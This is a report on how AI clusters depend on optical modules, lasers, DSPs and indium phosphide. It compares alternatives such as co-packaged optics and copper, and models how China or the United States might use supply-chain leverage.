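Share prices are a poor guide to how tight supply is. AOI's shares fell 60% in the month before its November results, and on 4 November Coherent's closed 56% below their 52-week high. The Information's *Lumentum Sell-Off After Marvell Offer Raises Chance of Alternate Bid* attributes that day's fall in AI-related shares to the American elections. Three weeks later, *Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom* (Uko, 2026) still described indium phosphide as tightly constrained.

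## Whether other ways of linking GPUs reduce the dependence

In late 2026, co-packaged optics is the only alternative in production that could end a cluster's reliance on Chinese assemblers for most of its modules. It mainly shifts the dependence to other companies, because the links then rely on Nvidia or Broadcom for the switch and usually on TSMC for the optical chips, while the lasers still come from the same few suppliers. Copper removes the dependence entirely, but only over a few metres. Designs that use fewer links would reduce demand at every layer of the supply chain, but would make clusters somewhat less flexible.

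### Copper cables

A plain copper cable needs no laser, DSP or module and uses almost no power. In the worked example of 100,000 GPUs, using copper in the first layer cuts the number of modules per GPU from 3.5 to 2.0. But few of the newest clusters can use copper in that layer. Nvidia's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency* explains that GPU racks have become so dense that operators now put the first switch at the end of the row, too far away for copper.

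Active electrical cables, which contain powered chips, reach about three metres, enough to connect neighbouring racks but not a whole row. American companies such as Credo and Marvell design the chips, so using these cables also creates a dependence on chip suppliers.

Copper is more likely to remain in use in the scale-up network. Nvidia has kept using it there by packing more GPUs within the cables' reach, and its planned Kyber rack would double the number of GPU packages from 72 to 144. Patel and colleagues also describe co-packaged copper, in which the cable plugs into the chip's package and bypasses the circuit board. This could carry the next generation of 400-gigabit lanes inside a rack. Luxshare, a Chinese company, is one of its developers.

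Copper will be harder to use in larger scale-up systems. Drew Alduino, who runs optical infrastructure at Meta, said in March that those with more than 256 processors will probably need optical links, according to Converge Digest's *Optica Executive Forum* (2026).

### Modules without a DSP

A linear pluggable module has no DSP, so the switch chip drives the modulator directly and the chip at the other end has to correct the distortion. Patel and colleagues estimate that the DSP accounts for about half of a module's power and 20 to 30% of its material cost. They calculate that using linear modules in the compute network would cut a cluster's transceiver power by 36% and its total network power by 16%.

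Linear modules can cover most of the distances inside a data centre, but buyers have been slow to adopt them. Engineers have to match a linear module to its switch, whereas an ordinary module works in almost any switch. Faster lanes leave less margin for error in the matching.

These modules would reduce the industry's dependence on Marvell and Broadcom for DSPs. They would not reduce its dependence on module assemblers, because the same companies make both kinds of module. Chinese module makers might even gain from the change, since DSPs are the part for which they depend most on foreign suppliers.

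### How co-packaged optics works

In an ordinary switch, the electrical signal crosses 15 to 30 cm of circuit board and connectors to reach the plug-in module. Co-packaged optics (CPO) moves the modulators and photodetectors into small units called optical engines, which sit beside the switch chip in the same package. Nvidia puts the electrical loss at up to 22 decibels with a plug-in module and about 4 with CPO. At those losses, about 40% of the signal's power reaches the optical engine, compared with less than 1% for a plug-in module, so the link no longer needs a DSP at that end.

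The lasers are usually kept outside the package, because heat makes them wear out sooner and they are the part most likely to fail. Removable laser modules on the front panel send steady light through fibres to the engines, which encode the data onto it. CPO links can reach as far as the plug-in modules they replace, typically 500 metres or 2 km.

CPO switches replace the plug-in modules on switches but not those on the servers' network cards. A three-layer network for 100,000 GPUs would therefore need 100,000 modules instead of 350,000 or 600,000, a reduction of 71% or 83%.

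The largest known deployment is Lambda's cluster in Quebec, which has more than 10,000 GPUs. Rojas (2026), in *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches*, reports that the cluster uses Nvidia's 144-port InfiniBand switches and runs customers' work. Two tiers of these switches can connect at most 10,368 GPUs without blocking, so Lambda's cluster is about as large as that design allows.

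The Ethernet version of Nvidia's co-packaged optics (CPO) switch entered full production in August 2026. Nvidia lists CoreWeave, Lambda, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle as the first adopters. Broadcom was shipping limited numbers of its own CPO switch in July, according to Telecompaper's *Nvidia and Broadcom ramp up CPO switch production*, which cites TrendForce.

Plug-in modules will remain important for years. Cignal AI expects modest CPO deployment in 2026 and tens of millions of ports a year by 2030. Even 50 million ports would be about half the number of plug-in modules that TrendForce expects manufacturers to ship in 2026. Nvidia's newest Ethernet switch chip also supports both kinds of optics, so customers can buy the chip without choosing CPO.

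### Nvidia's claims for its photonic switches

Nvidia claims that its CPO switches need a quarter as many lasers as plug-in modules, with one laser for every four lanes instead of one per lane. Modules with EMLs do need one per lane, but FiberMall's silicon photonics design already uses one for every four. Nearly all 1.6T modules use silicon photonics, so CPO could save few or no lasers compared with them.

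CPO also needs more powerful lasers. 许 points out that Nvidia counts its savings per port, while the number of ports is growing very quickly. CPO is therefore unlikely to relieve the shortage of indium phosphide (InP) lasers.

The power claim has changed over time. Nvidia first claimed a 3.5-fold improvement in efficiency and now claims a fivefold one.

| Source | Plug-in optics | CPO | Improvement |
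|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, earlier claim | 30 W per interface | 9 W | 3.3-fold, which Nvidia gives as 3.5 |
| Nvidia, current claim | 25 W per port | 5 W | 5-fold |
| Patel and colleagues, Nvidia's switch | 16–17 W per 800G | 4–5 W | 3.7-fold |
| Meta, Broadcom's switch | 15 W per 800G | 5.4 W | 2.8-fold |

The sources differ more about the power use of plug-in modules than about that of CPO. Nvidia's figure of 25 to 30 watts is close to the power of a 1.6T module, which serves two 800G ports. Nvidia may be counting a faster module or adding the power the switch chip uses to drive the signal across the board. A three- to fourfold improvement has the best support.

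For a whole cluster, the benefit of CPO is small because networking uses only about 9% of the power. Patel and colleagues estimate that CPO on a three-layer network would cut the cluster's power by 2% and its capital cost by 3%. In their example of 200,000 GPUs, a 2% saving would free enough power for about 4,000 more.

CPO saves more if its switches have enough ports to remove a layer of the network. Nvidia's largest CPO switch has 512 ports at 800 gigabits per second, so two layers of switches can connect 131,072 GPUs. Patel and colleagues estimate that this setup saves a total of up to 4% of power and 7% of cost. Part of the savings comes from the flatter network rather than from CPO itself, and OpenAI and Microsoft have flattened their networks with plug-in modules.

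### When a built-in part fails

A technician can replace a faulty plug-in module in seconds. ServeTheHome's *Broadcom CPO Reliability Testing with TH5-Bailly* points out that a fault in a switch with co-packaged optics (CPO) may require removing the whole switch and working inside it. How disruptive a failure is depends on which part fails and how the switch is designed.

Lasers cause the least trouble, because technicians can swap their modules from the front. A failed module still affects more than one link. Nvidia's 144-port switch has 18 laser modules, one for every eight ports.

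Optical engines are harder to replace. The 144-port switch holds them in groups of three on detachable sub-assemblies. Each port spreads its data over four switch chips, so a failed engine would cut the bandwidth of eight ports by a quarter each but leave them all connected, provided the remaining lanes kept working. In the Ethernet version, Nvidia solders the engines in place and includes four spares for every 32 in use. Once a package has used up its spares, the next failure permanently reduces its capacity unless the operator replaces the package.

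Spare engines also help Nvidia manufacture the switch. If each engine had a 99% chance of working, only 72% of packages with 32 engines would have no faulty ones. With four spares that could each replace any faulty engine, more than 99.9% of packages would be usable.

Fibres inside the switch are another weak point. Patel and colleagues write that an engineer replacing a broken fibre connector has to open the switch and thread the new connector through without disturbing its neighbours. Nvidia nevertheless advertises CPO as easier to service than plug-in modules, which is plausible only if failures inside the switch are very rare.

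Meta's tests suggest that CPO is more reliable than plug-in modules. A 400G port on Broadcom's CPO switches averaged 2.6 million hours between failures, against about 550,000 for a plug-in one. At those rates, 100,000 ports would have about one failure a day with CPO and four with plug-in modules. Alduino said that after 15 million port-hours of testing, Meta had not seen a CPO failure it could not repair. By March 2026 Meta had tested for more than 50 million hours, and early results still favoured CPO.

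Patel and colleagues caution that 15 million port-hours amounts to only 15 switches running for about 11 months in a laboratory. A working data centre has more dust and more variable temperatures. Lambda's cluster will provide better evidence. So far, Lambda has reported a median temperature of 36°C for the optics, compared with 51°C for plug-in modules, and up to 10% lower delay. Cooler lasers and engines should last longer, but Lambda has not yet run the system long enough to show this. Nvidia claims 15 times higher reliability, which is three times what Meta measured on Broadcom's hardware.

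More reliable optics may also be worth less than their makers suggest. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* claims that fewer interruptions could halve the cost of training. That estimate seems far too high, because Meta attributed only 8.4% of the interruptions in its Llama 3 training run to network switches and cables. Araujo and colleagues also found that failures of the modules on network cards do the most damage to training, and CPO switches leave those modules in place.

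### Who gains from co-packaged optics

CPO moves money from module makers to switch makers. Patel and colleagues estimate that filling Nvidia's 144-port switch with plug-in modules would cost $72,000 at generic prices. The engines and lasers that replace the modules cost Nvidia $35,000 to $40,000, but customers would pay $80,000 to $90,000 for them at a 60% gross margin. Nvidia would keep about $50,000 of that as gross profit.

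Buyers would also lose bargaining power. A cloud company can choose its modules separately from the switch and have several module makers compete for its orders. With CPO, it buys the optics from the switch maker, usually Nvidia or Broadcom for AI clusters. Google is particularly reluctant to adopt CPO, according to Patel and colleagues, though mostly because of doubts about reliability.

The manufacturing moves largely to Taiwan. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet Photonics Enters Full Production With 4x Fewer Lasers* lists Nvidia's suppliers for each stage. TSMC makes the silicon photonics chips, SPIL of Taiwan packages and tests them, Lumentum makes the lasers, TFC builds them into modules, and Foxconn of Taiwan assembles the switch. TFC is based in Suzhou, China, so the supply chain still includes a Chinese company.

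Co-packaged optics also shifts the cost of defects from the module vendor to the company that integrates the system, as Yi and Wilkerson (2026) point out in *3D optoelectronics and co-packaged optics*. One bad optical engine can ruin a package that also contains an expensive switch chip.

CPO is still an improvement for an American buyer worried about China. It replaces a dependence on Innolight and Eoptolink with a heavier one on TSMC. This adds little risk, because a stoppage at TSMC would cut off most GPUs anyway. Capacity is the more immediate problem. According to Telecompaper, TrendForce lists engine yields, silicon photonics production and advanced packaging as possible limits on CPO's growth.

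Laser makers gain in either case. 鲍 reports that Lumentum expects demand for its most powerful CPO lasers to start growing quickly in the second half of 2027, with its leading customer deploying CPO on a large scale in 2028. Those lasers will need the same InP capacity that Lumentum has already sold into early 2029.

### Near-packaged optics and the Chinese module makers

Near-packaged optics (NPO) puts the optical engine on a separate board or substrate close to the switch chip or GPU, usually in a socket. The electrical path is longer than with CPO, so NPO saves somewhat less power, but a technician can replace a failed engine without discarding the chip. The boundary between NPO and CPO is blurry, and Patel and colleagues note that Nvidia's detachable sub-assemblies would count as near-packaged under a strict definition.

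NPO suits the Chinese module makers because the engine remains a separate product that they can design, test and sell. Eoptolink says companies will compete in NPO on the same skills as in plug-in modules, including design, volume production and yield, according to 第一财经's *新易盛：正和客户密切合作推进NPO相关业务，预计2027年下半年开始商业起量* (2026). The argument is reasonable, though Eoptolink has an interest in making it. The company expects batch deliveries in 2027 and large volumes in 2028.

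Innolight has a similar timetable. It expects two major customers to start buying NPO in volume in the second half of 2027, with a larger increase in 2028, according to 第一财经's *中际旭创：2027年期间有望陆续完成NPO产品导入* (2026). DIGITIMES's *Innolight starts US NPO pilot production with Tower for AI optical interconnects* (2026) reports that Innolight's first product, developed with the Israeli foundry Tower, has entered early production at Tower's plant in California. An important stage of production is therefore in the United States, but Innolight remains the supplier.

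Innolight expects to sell NPO mainly for scale-up networks, where it would replace copper instead of plug-in modules. Lumentum also describes NPO as entirely additional demand. Optical scale-up links would therefore increase the dependence on optics, possibly by a lot. Each GPU in a GB300 rack has 7.2 terabits a second of scale-up bandwidth in each direction, or 36 lanes of 200 gigabits a second. With one laser for every four lanes, each GPU would need nine lasers at its own end and nine at the switch. A three-layer scale-out network needs six lasers per GPU at the same ratio, so adding optical scale-up links would raise the total from six to 24.

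The same calculation applies to CPO, and Patel and colleagues expect scale-up to become its main market. They think Nvidia's Feynman GPUs, the generation after Rubin, will be the first to use CPO widely. If they are right, the heaviest demand for lasers is still to come.

### Optical circuit switches

An ordinary switch turns light into electrical signals, reads each packet's destination, and turns the signals back into light. An optical circuit switch keeps the signal as light throughout. In the most common design, tiny movable mirrors reflect the beam from one fibre into another. The switch uses very little power, and because it works at any data rate, an operator can keep it through several generations of modules.

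A mirror-based optical circuit switch cannot direct individual packets. Each input connects to one output at a time, and moving the mirrors usually takes milliseconds, far longer than sending a packet. Operators therefore set the paths before a job or between its phases.

Google has used these switches for years in its clusters of TPUs, the company's own AI processors. Jouppi and colleagues at Google described the fourth generation in 2023. Each rack holds 64 chips in a 4 × 4 × 4 cube, with copper links inside the cube and optical links leaving its six faces. Circuit switches join 64 of these cubes into a system of 4,096 chips and can route around a faulty cube. The switches and other optical parts accounted for less than 5% of the system's cost and less than 3% of its power use.

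This layout needs few modules. Each of the cube's six faces has 16 links, so 96 links leave each cube of 64 chips, or 1.5 modules per chip. But a chip has direct links to only six neighbours, and traffic to any other chip has to pass through those in between. Google also needs a separate network, with its own modules, to connect one such system to another.

The saving is smaller in a conventional tree of switches. Replacing the top tier with circuit switches removes only the modules on the old top-tier switches, so a three-layer network would need five modules per GPU instead of six. Circuit switches also absorb some light, which can require brighter lasers or more sensitive receivers.

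Two research proposals go further. *Opus* would use circuit switches to connect GPUs that hold the same position in different servers, and *ACOS* (2026) would use many small, cheap switches instead of a few large ones. *ACOS* supports only common ways of dividing a training job, which makes it cheaper but less flexible. If 0.1% of GPUs were faulty, it could still give 32,768 working GPUs a complete network 98.9% of the time.

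Coherent sells a circuit switch with up to 300 ports that uses liquid crystals, while Lumentum's uses mirrors. Cignal AI forecasts that circuit switch sales outside Google will exceed $1 billion in 2026 and grow several-fold by 2030. The switches reduce the dependence on module makers, but clusters still rely on them because each link has a module at both ends.

### Micro-LED links

Micro-LED links could avoid InP altogether. In 2025, Microsoft researchers presented Mosaic, a design that replaces a few very fast lanes with hundreds of slow ones. Each lane has a microscopic LED, similar to those in some displays, and a bundle of fibre cores carries all the beams. LEDs are too slow for a 100-gigabit lane, but they can run a 2-gigabit lane without a laser or a DSP.

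The researchers built a prototype with 100 lanes of 2 gigabits per second each. They estimate that the design can scale to 800 gigabits per second, reach up to 50 metres and use as much as 68% less power than current optical links. Fifty metres is enough for a row of racks and many links to the first switch, but not for a whole large cluster.

Spare lanes make this kind of link very reliable, because the link can move data from a failed LED to a spare one. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* proposes a similar approach with short-range gallium arsenide lasers, and calculates that with 15% spare lanes a link would fail less than once in 100 million hours.

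There is little evidence that anyone ships micro-LED links in volume. If these links succeed, buyers would depend on makers of LED arrays and special fibre instead of laser makers. Taiwanese and Chinese display companies already have much of the relevant experience, so switching to micro-LEDs might not take the business out of China.

### Using fewer links

Wang, Ghobadi and colleagues at MIT and Meta proposed the rail-only network in 2023. They found that almost no pairs of GPUs exchange data directly when training a large language model. Most traffic stays inside a scale-up system or runs between GPUs with the same position in different systems. Their design gives each position its own set of switches, called a rail, and removes the upper layers of switches that connect the rails. To reach another rail, a GPU first sends its data through the scale-up network to a GPU on that rail.

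They calculated that this would cut the network's cost by 38 to 77% and its power use by 37 to 75% without slowing training. Models with many experts send more traffic between rails, and that traffic would take 8 to 11% longer.

The design can connect more GPUs when the scale-up systems are larger, because one tier of switches can connect as many systems as each switch has ports. With 512-port switches, that is 4,096 GPUs in eight-GPU servers. With 72-GPU racks it is 36,864, and the network would need two modules per GPU instead of four or six, or only one with CPO switches.

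A rail-only network is less flexible because it suits some combinations of jobs and GPUs much better than others. Many operators will prefer to reduce bandwidth in the upper layers instead of removing them. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on a network whose top layer had a seventh of full bandwidth. In a three-layer network, that reduction saves about 29% of the modules, counting one module per port.

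Some training methods can reduce the traffic between GPUs. In DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, several groups of GPUs each train their own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before combining their changes. With eight groups, the method matched ordinary training on a small language model while communicating 500 times less. A 2025 version sends the changes a piece at a time while training continues, and further reduces the peak bandwidth needed. The start-up Prime Intellect used a related method in 2024 to train a 10-billion-parameter model on computers on three continents.

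These methods save fewer modules than the 500-fold figure suggests, because each group still needs a fast network inside it. In Cisco's design for 73,728 GPUs, the links between the 32 groups use a third of the modules. A developer who trained with DiLoCo across those groups could remove nearly all of these links, cutting the modules per GPU from six to about four. It is less certain that training a frontier-sized model this way across 32 groups would match the results of ordinary training. Later work by the same laboratory found that the method compares better with ordinary training as models get larger, but the models tested were far smaller than the largest ones now in training.

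Using fewer optical links reduces demand for module assembly, DSPs and lasers at the same time, and operators could do it without waiting for a new factory. They have had little reason to, because modules are about 9% of a cluster's cost, but a severe shortage would give them one.

### Effects on each layer of supply

The table assumes a three-layer scale-out network with six modules per GPU, except where it says otherwise.

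| Alternative | Module assembly | DSPs | InP lasers | Who gains or carries more of the load | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper in the first layer | Relieves by a third | Relieves | Relieves | Makers of cables and their chips | Common, but only over short distances |
| Linear plug-in modules | No change | Relieves | No change | Switch-chip designers | Limited use |
| CPO on switches | Relieves by five-sixths | Relieves | Little or no relief, and needs stronger lasers | Nvidia, Broadcom, TSMC, laser makers | Early production |
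| NPO or CPO in scale-up | No relief, and new business for Chinese firms in NPO | Little change | Burdens heavily | Laser makers, foundries | Volume expected from 2027 |
| Circuit switches in the top tier | Relieves by a sixth | Relieves slightly | Relieves slightly, but may need brighter lasers | Google, Coherent, Lumentum | Long established at Google, growing elsewhere |
| Micro-LED links | Relieves short links | Relieves | Relieves | Makers of LED arrays and special fibre | Prototypes |
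| Rail-only network with one tier | Relieves by two-thirds | Relieves | Relieves | Scale-up networks | Proposed, with partial versions in use |
| Low-communication training | Relieves by up to a third | Relieves | Relieves | Nobody | Shown on smaller models |

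## Whether China or the United States could use the supply chain as leverage

China could disrupt the construction of American AI clusters for a year or more by cutting off optical modules, but this would ruin its own module makers. Restricting indium phosphide (InP), the material for the lasers, would hurt China far less, and China has required licences for InP exports since February 2025. The United States could badly damage Chinese module makers by withholding DSPs, but those firms' main customers are American cloud companies.

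### Bottlenecks and chokepoints

A bottleneck is an input whose shortage limits total output, whoever controls it. A chokepoint is an input that some actor can deliberately withhold and that others cannot soon replace. Lasers were a bottleneck in 2026 because Lumentum and its competitors could not make enough of them, but nobody was withholding them. InP wafers were both a bottleneck and a chokepoint, because demand exceeded supply everywhere and the Chinese government could refuse to let AXT, an American company that makes its wafers in Beijing, export them.

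A new factory anywhere relieves a bottleneck, but it relieves a chokepoint only if the government that controls the supply can't also control the new factory. When AXT adds capacity in Beijing, it eases the shortage but makes its foreign customers more dependent on Chinese permits.

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman coined the term "weaponized interdependence" in 2019 to describe how states use such positions. They observe that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs. A state can exploit a hub if it has legal authority over the hub, has institutions able to use that authority, and knows that others have no good alternative. The state can then cut rivals off (the chokepoint effect) or watch what passes through the hub (the panopticon effect). One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian messaging service for banks. American officials used SWIFT's records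 to trace terrorist finance after 2001, and SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure.

China requires AXT to apply for a permit for every customer order of indium phosphide (InP), so the Ministry of Commerce can refuse a shipment and also learns who is buying.

A government that cuts off modules or wafers loses leverage over time, as buyers find other sources. Banks use the SWIFT payments network because other banks do, so a new service has little to offer them, but nothing similar ties a buyer to Innolight once another company's module has passed the buyer's tests.

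### The argument that China could withhold modules

In May, the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, argued in *China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026) that China could use the supply chain as leverage. The report says Innolight and Eoptolink supply most of the fast transceivers in American data centres. It puts the number of transceivers in one cluster of Nvidia GB200 processors at nearly 18,500, close to the 18,432 in Cisco's design for 4,608 GPUs.

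This dependence gives China leverage only if American builders truly need the Chinese firms, Beijing can stop those firms' shipments from every country, replacements would be slow to arrive, and China can withstand the consequences.

American buyers do depend on Chinese makers. Three of them, Innolight, Eoptolink and HG Genuine, together hold 51% of the market, according to Cignal AI (2026). TrendForce expects Chinese makers to have about 56% of contract manufacturing capacity in 2026, I-Connect007 reports. Nvidia is less exposed than some other American buyers because it gets many of its modules from Fabrinet.

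Beijing could easily stop exports from China itself, and it has blocked exports of finished components before. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used emergency powers to take control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. Within weeks, Honda had to cut car production. China began to allow exports again in November.

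Stopping shipments from Thailand would be harder. *Orange Man Attempted Chinese Transceiver Ban*, a post on the investor blog Irrational Analysis, describes South-East Asian companies that license the Chinese firms' designs and do nearly all the important production steps themselves, from aligning the optics to the final burn-in. Such a factory could keep working without its parent's help for a while. But Innolight owns a controlling stake in its overseas business, and the Chinese government could heavily pressure executives who live in China. It could also stop the packaging materials, substrates and passive components that the factories import. A host government might try to take over a factory, as the Dutch did, but it could not easily replace those parts.

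Beijing would also have trouble singling out American customers. *Chained to China* (2025), a report by USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, notes practical barriers to withholding Chinese circuit boards only from American users. Modules present a similar problem because many go to contractors in other countries, who build them into servers and switches for American companies. Beijing would have to check where each shipment ended up or cut off buyers in many countries at once.

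A cut-off would hurt because fully replacing Innolight and Eoptolink would probably take two to four years. Chinese official media stress this delay to discourage American restrictions, as in Science and Technology Daily's *U.S. Targets Chinese Optical Transceivers at Its Own Risk* (2026).

A cut-off would do little harm to China's economy but would be disastrous for its optics companies. At the early-2026 rate, Chinese firms sell about $18 billion of data-centre optics a year. Even if they exported all of it, that would be about half a percent of China's goods exports, which were roughly $3.8 trillion in 2025. Innolight, however, makes nearly all its sales outside mainland China. Its shares fell as much as 16% after a report that Washington was drafting an import ban, according to The Next Web's *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres*. After a cut-off, foreign buyers would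 have little reason to trust Chinese suppliers again, so China would probably lose much of the industry permanently.

China could therefore use the supply chain as leverage, but doing so would make sense only in a very serious dispute. A war over Taiwan would be serious enough, but it would probably also stop TSMC's production of GPUs, and then a shortage of modules to connect them would matter much less. The threat is most relevant in a severe trade conflict that leaves Taiwan's factories running.

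### A module cut-off month by month

The effect would depend on how far Beijing went. Suppose Chinese firms supply 70% of the fast modules foreign buyers get, roughly those firms' share of modules at 800G and above, and half of that supply comes from factories in South-East Asia. Suppose also that buyers have one month's supply in stock, the South-East Asian factories have enough Chinese parts for two months, and other module makers expand at Coherent's recent pace of two and a half times in two years. The figures for stocks and the South-East Asian share are guesses, because there are no good public data on either.

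The table shows monthly supply, including modules from stock, as a percentage of the level before the cut-off.

| Month | China blocks finished modules | China blocks modules and parts | Chinese firms stop supplying from every country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 64 |
| 3 | 100 | 67 | 34 |
| 6 | 73 | 38 | 38 |
| 12 | 82 | 47 | 47 |

If China blocked only finished modules, stocks and South-East Asian output would protect buyers for about three months, after which they would lose around a quarter of their supply. If it also blocked parts, the South-East Asian factories would stop in the third month. The table assumes that these factories never find other parts, but they probably would find some within a year, so supply in month 12 could be from 47% to 82%.

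In the most severe version, supply falls to about a third by the third month. Each extra month of stock would delay this by about six weeks. Other module makers might also expand faster than Coherent has, because they could buy the American and Japanese DSPs and lasers that the Chinese firms no longer needed. If they grew as fast as Innolight did in the year to early 2026, supply would recover to 51% after six months and 87% after a year. This is optimistic, because new suppliers would first have to pass qualification.

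Washington would probably respond by stopping sales of DSPs and lasers to the Chinese firms. This would do little extra harm to their exports, which would already have ended. It would hurt Chinese cloud companies more, because their module suppliers would be limited to their existing stocks of foreign chips.

Existing American clusters would keep running, since they need few replacement modules. New clusters could use fewer modules per GPU. An operator who built only one of the two planes in Cisco's design would need 3.5 modules per GPU instead of six, so 38% of the usual module supply could connect about 65% of the usual number of GPUs, at half the bandwidth. The largest buyers would also outbid everyone else. But these percentages are relative to past supply, and buyers plan to install far more modules each year. If their needs doubled over the year, 47% of the usual supply would meet less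 than a quarter of them.

A complete cut-off would therefore delay many new training clusters, probably by somewhere between several months and two years.

### China's controls on indium phosphide

China announced its indium export controls in February 2025, on the day new American tariffs on Chinese goods took effect. The controls require exporters to get a licence but do not ban exports. *The Material Crunch* (Zhou, 2026) lists the controlled items as InP, trimethylindium, triethylindium and related production technology. Laser makers feed trimethylindium into reactors to grow the layers of a laser. The controls do not cover indium metal.

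AXT's results are the best public record of how the licensing has worked. *Semiconductor Today* has covered them every quarter, most recently in *AXT returns to profit, driven by record quarterly revenue from InP* and *AXT’s revenue grows 162% year-on-year to record $73.4m in Q3*.

| Quarter | AXT's InP revenue | AXT's total revenue | Permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | $3.6m | $18.0m | First InP permits arrived in late June |
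| Q3 2025 | $13.1m | $28.0m | Took about 60 business days |
| Q4 2025 | – | $23.0m | Fewer than AXT expected |
| Q1 2026 | $13.6m | $26.9m | Slightly more than AXT expected |
| Q2 2026 | $30.7m | $47.6m | China began approving a new batch in late May |
| Q3 2026 | $54.3m | $73.4m | Not the main limit on sales |

The delays were worst in the first year. Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s Q4/2025 revenue constrained by delay in China export permits* (2026) reports that AXT missed its fourth-quarter 2025 revenue forecast of $27 million to $30 million because it received too few permits. The ministry also refused some applications for the first time and told AXT to resubmit them with more information. According to MarketBeat, AXT's managers described the process as "not transparent". In the first quarter of 2026, North America provided only 1% of AXT's revenue, down from 6% a year earlier. That share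 understates American dependence, since some AXT wafers reach American companies through firms outside North America that grow the laser layers.

The delays affected laser makers in other countries. *China's control over indium phosphide exports threatens AI data centre rollout* (Chen and Mo, 2026) reports that the delays disrupted two Taiwanese suppliers, VPEC and LandMark. Coherent's chief executive, Jim Anderson, joined President Trump's trip to China in May 2026, partly to raise the problem, which American and Chinese trade negotiators had also discussed in Seoul.

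China then began approving a new batch of exports in late May, though suppliers described the relief as limited in *China's InP export relief falls short, suppliers race to secure 2027 supply* (Han, 2026). By August it had eased some controls on wafers, according to *Long-term contracts tie up InP capacity due to data center optics demand* (Liu, 2026). The May approvals began within about two weeks of Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, which suggests that Beijing uses permits to bargain. But applications take about three months, so some of those approvals might have come without the summit.

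In May AXT called export permits its most significant challenge, but by November its main problem was meeting demand. It had more than $500 million of orders, was rationing supply to all its customers and said demand was growing faster than it could add capacity. CFi.CN's *AXT磷化铟爆发式增长 光互连核心供应商地位夯实* (2026) reports that AXT expected revenue of about $90 million in the fourth quarter and already had most of the shipping permits it needed. InP was still scarce in late November, after the worst of the licensing delays had passed.

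Chen and Mo put the average price of a 6-inch InP wafer at $5,000, up 250% since the controls began, though strong demand must explain part of the increase. The higher price adds little to the cost of a module. If a wafer yielded only 5,000 good lasers, the extra $3,600 or so would add about 70 cents to each laser and less than $6 to a module with eight of them. Laser makers can easily pay that, so the controls do harm mainly when wafers don't arrive.

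The licensing also favours laser makers in China, who can buy AXT's wafers without a permit. AXT's sales to them more than doubled in each of the first two quarters of 2026, and China provided over half of its revenue in the second quarter. This helps Chinese companies in a part of the supply chain where they have been weak. The effect may not be deliberate. Chinese wafer makers need export approval too, and a source at one of them told Reuters there was no evidence that the government favoured domestic firms over AXT.

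### A complete ban on indium phosphide exports

American technology companies have warned White House officials that China might respond to the proposed ban on its transceivers by stopping InP exports, according to AsiaOne's *Trump's China data centre curb advances despite Amazon, Google, Meta lobbying* (2026). *Irrational Analysis* expects retaliation, but thinks InP wafers would still eventually get out of China.

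If AXT makes 30% of the world's InP wafers and exports half of them, a complete export ban would remove about a fifth of the wafers available outside China. Little would change for the first three months or so, while laser makers used up their stocks and finished the wafers already in their factories. Their output would then start to fall, and module makers would soon receive fewer lasers.

Between six and twelve months after the ban, AXT's customers, including Coherent, Lumentum and LandMark, would probably be seriously short of wafers. Sumitomo Electric could not easily make up the difference because it uses much of its own output. Analysts told Reuters that a new wafer plant takes two to three years, so the shortage could last into a third year.

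A ban would also hurt Chinese module makers, which buy many lasers from American and Japanese firms. They could buy from Chinese laser makers instead, which would have plenty of wafers, but they would struggle to find enough lasers for the fastest modules.

An InP ban would still cost China much less than a module cut-off. AXT expects customers outside China to provide 40 to 60% of its revenue. That share would have been at most about $44 million in the third quarter, and Chinese module makers earn about a hundred times as much. Paul Triolo, of the consulting firm Albright Stonebridge Group, told Reuters that Beijing can slow exports of materials, or attach conditions to them, without blocking finished products. Beijing is more likely to apply pressure this way, since it can adjust the restrictions, deny that they are sanctions and reverse them within weeks.

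China could also restrict rare earths. Cignal AI warns that this could interrupt InP production and the supply of optical isolators, small parts that stop reflected light from re-entering a laser and destabilising it.

### American leverage over Chinese module makers

The United States has the most leverage over DSPs, because Chinese module makers have no ready substitute for Marvell's and Broadcom's. TSMC makes the most advanced ones in Taiwan, but American export law can cover chips made abroad with American technology, as it did for Huawei in 2020. Such restrictions can work quickly. In April 2018 the United States banned its companies from selling to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, and within a month ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped. The United States lifted the ban in July after ZTE agreed to pay a $1 billion fine.

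Losing access to DSPs would hurt Innolight similarly, but it would also hurt Innolight's customers. Innolight and Eoptolink earned 87% and 78% of their 2024 revenue outside China, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, so a DSP ban would mostly deprive data centres outside China of modules. American buyers would be affected much as they would be by a Chinese export ban. Washington could try to license DSPs only for modules that leave China, but it would then have to rely on the module makers' records or on inspections to track millions of small chips.

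Lasers give the United States less leverage. Japanese and Taiwanese firms also make them, so Washington would need help from allies, and Chinese companies already make CW lasers in volume. Chinese module makers can also reduce their need for DSPs by making linear modules, though these work with fewer switches.

Access to the American market is very important to Innolight but much less so to the Chinese government. The threat of losing that market might persuade Innolight to move more production abroad or accept inspections, but it would probably not persuade Beijing to change its policy on rare earths or Taiwan.

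The United States has so far used little of this power. TrendForce's *Optical Interconnect Supply Chain Restructuring and Opportunities* finds that American export controls do not ban optical products as standalone items. But the controls now cover whole AI computing systems, so suppliers of optical parts face strict checks on how the parts will be used and in which system. The Pentagon has also put Innolight on its 1260H list of Chinese military companies. The list mainly affects American government purchasing and does not by itself stop Marvell from selling DSPs to Innolight.

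### Whether mutual dependence is safe

Cignal AI describes the relationship between China and the United States as "mutually assured destruction", since each country makes parts that the other needs. It also argues that the United States has limited leverage and could not respond if China withheld key components. These claims are hard to reconcile, because mutually assured destruction requires both sides to be able to retaliate. China's dependence on American DSPs suggests that the United States could respond, but would do itself serious harm.

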